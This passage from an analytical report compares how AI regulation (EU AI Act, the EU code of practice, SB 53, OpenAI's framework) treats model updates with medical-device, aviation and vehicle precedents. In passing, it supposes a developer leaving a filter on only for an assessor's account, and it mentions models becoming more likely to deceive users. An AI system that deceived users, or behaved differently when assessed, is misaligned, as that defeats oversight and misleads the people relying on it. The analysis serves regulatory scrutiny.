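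Nobody can draw up a comparable list of cases for a general-purpose model. Birch's customers might use its model to write software, rank job applicants or ask about their medication, and some will find uses that Birch never considered. Ferrario recommends that makers state a system's purpose precisely enough to test, including when the system generates text or images. Cedar could state its system's purpose that precisely in a page, but Birch would first have to forbid most of the uses its customers pay for.

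The EU code works around the problem by starting from harms. Every signatory must consider the four categories that also appear in OpenAI's governance framework, including cyber offence and loss of control. Testers can design an experiment for each category without knowing who the customers are. This list is probably the best available substitute for an intended purpose, but it leaves out more ordinary failures. For example, if Birch's model systematically underrates applicants who took a career break, a report on severe risks need not mention it. Cedar then has to discover the problem, although it knows much less than Birch about how the model works.

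The CE mark on a general-purpose product such as a laptop covers matters such as electric shock and radio interference but not what the owner does with it, so a laptop used for fraud still conforms. One could argue that the law should treat AI models the same way and leave misuse to the police. The comparison is fair for many uses, since a model that drafts a dishonest letter adds little to what a word processor offers. It is much weaker for the harms on the code's list, because a model, unlike a laptop, may supply the expertise for an attack, and its developer can often make it refuse.

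### The PIP implants

Even outside assessment against clear requirements can fail if the maker sells something different from what it showed the assessors. A well-known European example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company whose silicone breast implants went to an estimated 400,000 women worldwide. Because the maker's own declaration is not enough for breast implants, PIP hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland.

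PIP's documents named an approved medical-grade gel, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, it visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that staff had hidden the industrial silicone from the auditors. In 2013, a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

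Courts found it harder to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should also have to pay. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued it for €40,000, and the German courts referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court held that the medical device directive then in force imposed no general duty on a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read a maker's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

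The national courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had lacked sufficient grounds for suspicion. In a separate case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

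The assessment had some value, since an implant that matched PIP's documents would have contained the approved gel. But nobody outside the company established that the implants leaving the factory matched the documents. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices addresses this by requiring notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of what the maker produces.

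PIP had to buy and store industrial silicone, then hide it before each visit. The developer of a hosted AI system can switch a filter off for its customers and leave it on for the assessor's account, with no physical stock for an inspector to find. The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit makers periodically and lets them run further tests on systems they have certified, but it does not expressly require surprise visits. Cedar assesses itself, so it would not face these audits. For Birch's model, the code provides for independent evaluation in many cases, but no outside body has to confirm afterwards that customers are using the model the evaluators tested.

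## When an update needs a new assessment

PIP deliberately sold implants that differed from the ones in its documents. An honest company's product can also stop matching its documents as the company improves it. Every change to an AI system makes its last assessment slightly less accurate, but no company could repeat the whole assessment each time an engineer rewrites a line of the system prompt. Lawmakers therefore need a test for which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. The EU has one test for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, while California leaves most of the decision to the developer.

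### High-risk systems

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, the maker must assess a system again after a "substantial modification", even if it will supply the new version only to existing customers. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose.

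A change of purpose is usually easy to recognise. Cedar, the invented company whose software ranks job applicants, would need a new assessment if it began selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss. But if Cedar had originally described the purpose as "supporting staffing decisions", it could argue that this already covered dismissals. The Commission's draft guidelines hold the maker responsible for describing the purpose clearly and unambiguously, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

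Effects on compliance are harder to judge. The Act's recitals mention a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples of changes that affect compliance, but a change in behaviour may matter more. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documents a language model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before an update and 10.8% afterwards. Article 3(23) has no numerical threshold, so these figures alone are not enough to determine whether the update was a substantial modification. The new version is probably no longer accurate enough if the old one was right to recommend urgent care that often, but the update may be an improvement if the old version was sending healthy people to hospital.

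Cedar may also have to judge changes that it did not make. If Birch retrains the model behind Cedar's software, the software may rank the same applicants differently even though Cedar has not changed its own code. Cedar can limit this problem by staying on a fixed version of Birch's model for as long as Birch offers one. It can also plan for model updates in its first assessment by setting tests that each new version must pass.

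Article 43(4) has an exemption for systems that keep learning after sale. A change does not count as substantial if the maker planned it, assessed it in the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, the maker of a credit-scoring system could plan to retrain it every month on new loans, within stated limits on how far its accuracy may change. US medical device regulators approve similar plans. The exemption only removes the need for a new conformity assessment, so a planned retraining that left the system too inaccurate would still breach the Act.

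Nobody has applied these rules yet, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no conformity assessment to renew. Under Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, what matters is whether the developer's own argument for releasing the model still holds. The developer must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

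- One of the conditions under which the developer said its reasoning would fail has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) or affordances (such as access to tools) have changed materially, or will.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
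- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

A model can therefore need a new report even if its developer has changed nothing. Article 3(23), by contrast, requires a change to the system.

The deadline depends on the reason for the update. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change. It must then give the report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

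Suppose Birch, which released its model on 1 March 2027, wants to add a tool that lets the model operate a customer's computer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 June 2027 | Birch has finished the new risk assessment and confirms the updated report |
| Monday 7 June | Customers get the tool |
| Friday 11 June | Last day for the updated report to reach the AI Office |
| Friday 2 July | Last day if Birch also uses the 15-business-day delay |

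The code allows the same delay for an update as for a first report, on the same conditions, and the delay appears to start when the five days end. If so, the Office could receive the full account of a new tool 25 days after customers started using it, compared with 21 days for a new model.

When the grounds arise in some other way, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. If someone publishes a reliable way to bypass Birch's filters, Birch doesn't have to take the model offline while it updates the report. It has to act sooner only if it finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, or foresees that they soon won't be. It must then take whatever measures are necessary, such as restricting access, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

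Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. This catches gradual changes that never seemed important enough to report. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified. The one-month exception is sensible, since a report on the new model would soon follow, but the code does not specify what happens if the release is delayed.

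### Models similar to one already assessed

Under Appendix 2 of the code, a developer decides whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. A smaller version of Birch's model might meet the test for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk, if Birch had trained it mainly on computer code.

The model has to meet three conditions. After looking for risks, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And the developer must know of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard or access to a new tool, that could materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the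 risk, but must leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know.

A developer that meets these conditions must still file a model report justifying the comparison. But it does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and it may avoid the public summary and the six-month update. The choice of reference model is important because meeting these conditions reduces the developer's work considerably.

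A reference model must either have gone on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Models from before the chapter's publication never had to go through the code's assessment, but this gap is fairly small because few new frontier models will score as low as a model from early 2025.

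Chains of comparisons could be a bigger problem. Suppose version B qualifies as similarly safe because it is close to version A, and Birch then wants to use B as the reference for version C. If the code allowed this, each version could be slightly more capable than the one before, and a late version could differ greatly from A without an outside evaluator ever having tested it. The code doesn't expressly forbid such chains, but it describes similarly safe models as having skipped or shortened parts of the full assessment. This suggests that B hasn't completed the assessment and can't be a reference. The AI Office should confirm that reading.

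If a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that it was unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Until then, the model that was compared with the original can stay on sale, even though the comparison no longer holds.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's governance framework contains a short section on updates, and its wording is looser than the code's in several places.

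| Subject | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month duty | Provide an updated report, unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Changes in use | Use or integration has changed materially | Use or integration into OpenAI's own systems materially increases risk |
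| Lighter tests between full assessments | Developers will run them at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI may run them from time to time |

These differences could determine whether a developer reports an update. If OpenAI gave a model a new tool without changing its weights, the model's affordances would have changed, so the code's exception would not apply. But under its own wording, OpenAI could conclude that the model's capabilities were materially the same and send nothing. The same problem would arise if a model became more likely to deceive its users without becoming more capable.

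The full EU framework that OpenAI summarises in this document may follow the code more closely. Either way, the looser wording doesn't release the company from the commitments it made by signing the code.

The lighter tests, which can be automated, are meant to show when a full assessment is necessary. OpenAI says they could be run when an updated model is released or when there is reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The code gives more specific examples, including elapsed time, added computation and wider user access. A fixed schedule has the advantage that models are tested even when nobody suspects a problem.

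OpenAI's document is less satisfactory as a Californian framework. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" and relies on the framework to explain how the company decides whether a model meets that description. OpenAI's framework never uses the phrase, and its rules on updating reports cover only models subject to the EU's AI Act. Because OpenAI treats the European and Californian reports as the same document, it could argue that the same rules apply to both. Californian readers should not have to infer this, particularly since disputes such as the one over Google's Deep Think upgrade are about whether a changed model needed a new report.

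### Ten small updates

A review threshold must specify which earlier version the new one is compared with. Suppose a developer, Birch, gives its model a risk score of 40 out of 100 at its last full assessment and plans to review the model again if the score changes by 5 points or more. It then releases ten updates, each of which adds 2 points. If Birch compares each update with the previous one, it never reviews the model, even though the score reaches 60, whereas comparing each update with the last full assessment would trigger a review at the third update.

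| Update | Score | Change from previous release | Change from last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 6: review |
| 4 | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 52 | 2 | 6: review |
| 7 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 56 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 58 | 2 | 6: review |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 2 |

If Birch compares each update with the previous release, it never reviews the model, and the score rises by half without anyone having to ask whether the risk is still acceptable. It would review the third, sixth and ninth updates if it compared each one with the last version it assessed.

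Random error makes comparison with the previous release even less reliable. If a model gives dangerous answers to 40% of 500 test questions, chance alone will typically move that score by about 2 percentage points. Birch's engineers could therefore honestly report no clear change after each update, even though a 20-point rise on the same test would be unmistakable.

The reviews do not limit how far the score can rise. Each one resets the comparison, so after the ninth update Birch would measure further changes from 58. Only a fixed limit, such as a rule in its safety framework against releasing any model that scores above 55, would stop the rise. With that rule, Birch would catch the eighth update only if it checked the score itself as well as the change.

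The legal tests imply different baselines.

| Rule | What triggers it | Baseline | When the work is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The first conformity assessment | Before the modified system goes on sale |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 | Grounds to think the justification no longer holds | The justification in the current model report | Before a deliberate change goes live; otherwise within a reasonable time |
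| EU code, six-month update | Any change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | The last report the AI Office received | Every six months |
| EU code, Appendix 2 | A material increase in risk ends the exemption | The reference model | Within six months if the reference model loses its status |
| SB 53 | A substantial modification | "An existing frontier model" | Before or at deployment |

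Both EU rules point to comparing each update with the last assessed version, and under either one Birch should stop at the third update. The test for a high-risk system is whether it still complies, which depends on all the changes together. The words "a change" in Article 3(23) therefore give its maker only weak grounds for judging each update alone.

SB 53 is the unclear case because its "existing" model could mean two things. If it means the version customers were using the day before an update, none of the ten updates needs a report. If it means the version described in the last transparency report, the third update needs one, assuming that 5 points counts as substantial. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since the public knows only the version in the report. A company can remove the doubt by stating in its framework which version it uses as the baseline.

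### Systems that keep learning

The example assumes separate releases that a company can count, but some systems change continuously. Ferrario describes a dispute over one such system at a hospital. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more elderly patients than the hospital's triage software was built for. For about a month, the maker retrains the software overnight on new cases. It also adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining decisions, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the maker does not oversee. Accuracy remains stable and the maker insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

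Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only while it keeps the same function, the same commitments about how it should work, and the same overall level of performance against them. The new constraints and explanations change the commitments, so the hospital has a new system unless the maker planned those changes in advance. The test is clear and an auditor could apply it, but it is stricter than the Act in one way. Taken literally, it would also count a system as new if its compliance rose to a higher level.

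AI agents can change without retraining, because they store memories of earlier tasks and adapt to them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. Its maker could not show that the agent had changed only in ways the maker had planned for.

One remedy is to restrict what may change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this for agents that assess credit applications. The agent may improve only its harness, the software around the model, and each adaptation becomes a numbered version that is tested before use. This would make the agent much easier to supervise, but it would learn more slowly. The approach would also suit American banks, which have no official template because the guidance that US banking regulators issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic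 AI.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) goes further and treats any change to a system's recorded configuration as a substantial modification. The paper also criticises conformity assessment for having no expiry date and no stated level of confidence. A certificate would be more informative if it gave, for example, the error rate the assessors had ruled out and how long that finding would remain valid.

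A full reassessment after every change would be impractical for most products. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's filters two days after launch, and a rule requiring it to wait for an assessor would have delayed the correction. The proposal works better if it requires companies to record every change, which they can do automatically at little cost, and to carry out a full assessment only when the recorded changes add up to more than a set amount.

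### Update opacity

Even an update that needs no new assessment can mislead the system's users. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley describes one form of this, "update opacity", in which expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, illustrate the problem with hypothetical software for emergency stroke care that recommends whether to treat a patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor them. After eight months of use, new firmware in the hospitals' CT scanners alters the images, so the maker retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system stays within the limits of its conformity assessment. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch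 between treatment and transfer.

After an update, doctors who have learned when to trust the software are relying on knowledge of an older version. In one scenario, the software wrongly recommends monitoring for a patient four days after the update, and the patient deteriorates. The junior doctor who made the decision did not know that the software's behaviour had changed for older people. The maker can show that its system complied, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the software.

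Ferrario and Hatherley don't want makers to announce every update, because busy doctors would stop reading the notices. They propose a threshold for disclosure that is lower than the threshold for reassessment. The maker records a set of measurements at deployment, written **m**(t₀), and takes the same measurements after each update, **m**(tᵢ). It warns users when

Δ(**m**(t₀), **m**(tᵢ)) > ε

Here Δ is the distance between the two sets of measurements, and ε is the largest distance that users can safely ignore. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute changes. If accuracy rises by 1 percentage point and the transfer rate for patients over 75 rises by 6 points, the distance is 7. The improvement in accuracy counts too, because either change could make the software behave differently from what doctors have learned to expect.

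The warning would be a line on the triage screen showing the date of the update and the group of patients affected. Doctors could open a short comparison of the software's old and new behaviour, and auditors would get a full technical record.

The authors compare every update with the version at deployment. In their example of five updates, only the last three need a warning. This catches gradual change, but it could bring back the overload they want to avoid. With Birch's ten updates and a threshold of 5, users would get eight warnings, one for each update from the third onwards. Measuring from the last version that users heard about would cut the warnings to three. It would also suit a doctor who joined the hospital last month and never knew the original version.

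The formula detects changes only in what the maker measures. If the maker in the stroke example had tracked accuracy alone, it would have seen a small improvement and warned nobody. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each maker, and they have not yet tested whether the warnings help people use a system better. Choosing the measurements will probably be the hardest part for a general-purpose model, because people rely on it for thousands of tasks.

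### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can lose track of changes to a product as easily as its users can. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

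In March 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It also removed the requirement for high g-forces before MCAS could activate. A false reading from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again.

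The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The safety analysis they had received still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed after false sensor readings had repeatedly activated MCAS, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

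An FAA spokesman later told the New York Times that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise. The threshold for review therefore depended on the danger engineers already had in mind. Low-speed flight had seemed less critical, even though pilots who have just taken off are close to the ground and have little time to work out what is wrong.

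Boeing made the change before certification rather than after sale. An accurate figure in the file might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within seconds, and it had left MCAS out of their manuals. But an FAA engineer who saw 2.5 degrees in the analysis would have had a reason to question those assumptions.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake by retesting a model only for the risk that worried it most at launch. If Birch's original report focused on biological weapons, its staff might treat the new computer-operating tool as a minor feature because it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of biology. Measure 7.6 guards against this by listing access to additional tools as a possible reason for a new report, and the full assessment that follows must cover every systemic risk. Birch itself would still decide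 whether the change was material enough to start a new assessment.

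## How medical device and vehicle regulators handle software updates

Regulators of other products have two main ways to avoid a gap like the one in the FAA's file on MCAS. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve particular changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Vehicle authorities in Europe and Japan approve a carmaker's procedure for changing software. US vehicle law requires neither kind of approval, so the regulator usually acts after a problem appears.

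### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A company normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

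The company submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the company can later make the changes it describes without applying again. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows this. It also lets the FDA require a certain level of performance after each change, suitable labelling, and a notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

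The current guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers three routes to the US market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, 510(k) is for devices that a company shows are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and De Novo is for new kinds of device with lower risks. The guidance replaced a 2024 edition. The FDA Group, a consulting firm, says the change removed references to Biden-era AI policy, so the 2024 definitions probably still apply.

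A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The company might plan to retrain the software on images from two more brands of X-ray machine.
- The modification protocol sets out, step by step, how the company will develop, test and release each change. It includes pass marks that the company chose in advance, such as the share of fractures the new version must find.
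- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks. Retraining on new machines could, for example, make the software worse at reading images from the old ones.

The company should test each version on data kept separate from the training data, generally from different hospitals. A plan can cover both software that updates itself and updates that engineers release by hand.

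A company doesn't need a plan for a change that wouldn't have required a new application anyway. It just documents the change in its own records. Some changes are too large or too vague for a plan. The FDA's draft guidance for devices of all kinds, as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, advises that a plan contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

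The FDA Group also lists new patient populations, changes that may need new clinical data, and fixes for safety problems or recalls, apparently as poor candidates for a plan. If the fracture software was for adults, the company would probably have to apply again before selling it for children. Safety fixes are often urgent, but they fit poorly in a plan because a company can't describe in advance how it will repair a fault that nobody has found.

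The company itself decides whether a change fits the plan. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for this decision (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the new version misses a pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The guidance also prevents one kind of gradual drift. If a rival using the 510(k) route compares its product with the fracture software after several planned updates, it must use the version that the FDA originally authorised, so that it doesn't rely on one the agency never examined. The EU code of practice has no rule this explicit for chains of similar AI models.

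### Fibresolve: an update under a plan

Fibresolve, software made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans. It helps doctors decide whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, or one of more than 200 other lung diseases. Scans often leave the answer unclear, and a surgical biopsy carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a plan for changing the software.

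Version 1 used only the scan. IMVARIA then added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with the original model's. If any of this information is missing, the software falls back on version 1. The plan therefore covered much more than routine retraining.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA employees, describes how the company tested the update. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Of these patients, 83 had the disease. Surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in about 95% of cases.

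| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All scans: other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Detailed scans only: patients with the disease correctly identified | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Detailed scans only: other patients correctly ruled out | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

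The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that version 2 was not worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more. The estimated difference in sensitivity, the share of sick patients identified, was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Version 2 could therefore be slightly worse than version 1, but a 10-point loss is very unlikely.

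If a company can reuse the 10-point margin for every update, small losses in performance could add up. The protocol would stop a long series of such losses because it also held version 2 to the fixed targets that version 1 had met. The company had to show statistically that sensitivity was above 30% and specificity (the share of other patients correctly ruled out) was above 80%. A new version that found only 30 of the 83 patients, or 36%, might pass the 10-point test, but a sample of this size would not clearly show a sensitivity above 30%. The fixed target is therefore the stricter limit here.

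Reusing the same patients makes the comparison fair, but each reuse weakens the test, because engineers who know how version 1 performed on these 300 people may make choices that happen to suit this group, even if they never train on the scans. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how version 2 handles newer scanners. The update did not improve detection among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, where both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

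### Few companies have plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted how many AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such plans. Only 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) did, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Public information about these plans is also incomplete. The researchers could find a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, an impact assessment for 72%, and a user notification plan for 74%. The most common way to tell users about changes was to revise the label or instructions, which 70% of the notification plans included. Only 33% included a notice in the software itself, where a doctor would be most likely to see it.

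Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not been identified. One possible reason is that a company must predict, before its first sale, which improvements it will want and how it will test them. Some companies may also rarely make changes large enough to need a new application.

The study measured how many companies use plans and what they disclose, so it doesn't show whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster. Evidence about AI devices in general is limited. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. A plan can ensure that a new version reads scans about as accurately as the old one, even if nobody has established that the old one helped patients.

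### Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 156

In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The approval covers subjects such as steering, braking and lights, each with its own technical regulation. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), added software updates to these subjects. According to the software company itemis, the regulation applies both to updates installed in a workshop and to those that a car downloads.

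The carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the set of procedures it uses for every update. It must be able to:

- identify each version of the software and the vehicles that have it
- check that an update is compatible with the rest of the vehicle
- decide whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and record why
- protect updates against tampering
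- tell owners what an update changes

Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company, describes how a carmaker gets the certificate. The carmaker submits documents describing the system to the authority, signs a declaration of compliance and demonstrates that the system works. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can then extend it for another three. The carmaker must also show that the vehicle itself can handle updates safely. For example, if a download fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

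UN Regulation No. 156 links software to approvals through an identifier, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software behind a car's steering approval under Regulation No. 79 has an R79SWIN. The carmaker must be able to show which software versions each identifier covers. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and compare it with the one in the approval. According to a working paper on the regulation's amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the carmaker needs a separate identifier for each approval it assesses during updates.

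Suppose a fictional carmaker, Dogwood, fixes a fault in its cars' radios. It records why the fix doesn't affect steering, braking or any other approved system, then sends out the update. The authority doesn't have to see the update first, and the identifiers stay the same.

Dogwood then writes an update that lets the car steer itself more sharply in bends. This changes something the authority approved, so Dogwood must return to the authority before releasing the update. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that the authority either extends the existing approval or grants a new one. Zastrow also warned that countries needed to harmonise their laws so that carmakers could install such updates in cars already registered.

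The authority reviews only the updates that need its attention, and it has already examined how Dogwood identifies them, but Dogwood still decides which updates those are. If its engineers wrongly conclude that an update has no effect on steering, the identifier won't change and the authority may learn of the update only after an accident. An audit makes this error less likely, because the authority can check past decisions and see who made them.

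Dogwood can also make that decision more easily than an AI developer, because the steering regulation contains measurable requirements, so an engineer can often calculate whether an update affects them.

### US vehicles: certification by the maker

In the United States, carmakers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve a vehicle before sale, but it can test vehicles, investigate them and order a recall.

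NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that Tesla began using a few Cybercabs commercially in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. These cars have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met all the applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that claim the same day, so it was examining Tesla's data and reasoning while passengers were already using the cars. Among other things, it wants to know how far the certification depended on Tesla's own view that some standards don't apply to such a car.

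Carmakers do not need NHTSA's approval for software updates either, but they may not knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires. If they find a safety defect, they must report it within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. This is legally a recall even if the repair is a download.

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, may move to a more detailed engineering analysis, and can then seek a recall. The process can be slow. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation from 2022 only in July 2026, citing the low hazard to drivers. An investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software reached the engineering analysis stage in March 2026 and covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After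 Software Updates*.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver must watch the road at all times. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December.

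The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, every US Tesla with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla said the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Its remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and could suspend drivers from using the system if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely come close to this rate.

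In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in some circumstances. It also opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether Tesla's software update was an adequate remedy. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 cars had crashed after receiving Tesla's Autopilot recall update. Even a good remedy would not prevent every crash among two million cars, so this count alone doesn't prove that the update failed. A fair assessment would compare crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update. But NHTSA also tested the cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, and could not find a difference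 between the old and new software in how the warnings began.

NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in May 2024 as part of its inquiry into whether the recall remedy was adequate. As of early December 2026, three years after the recall, the agency does not appear to have published a decision.

The same question has come up with Waymo's driverless taxis, which sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus was still showing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected vehicles had received new software by the time Waymo reported the recall in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. According to CBT News, the agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update.

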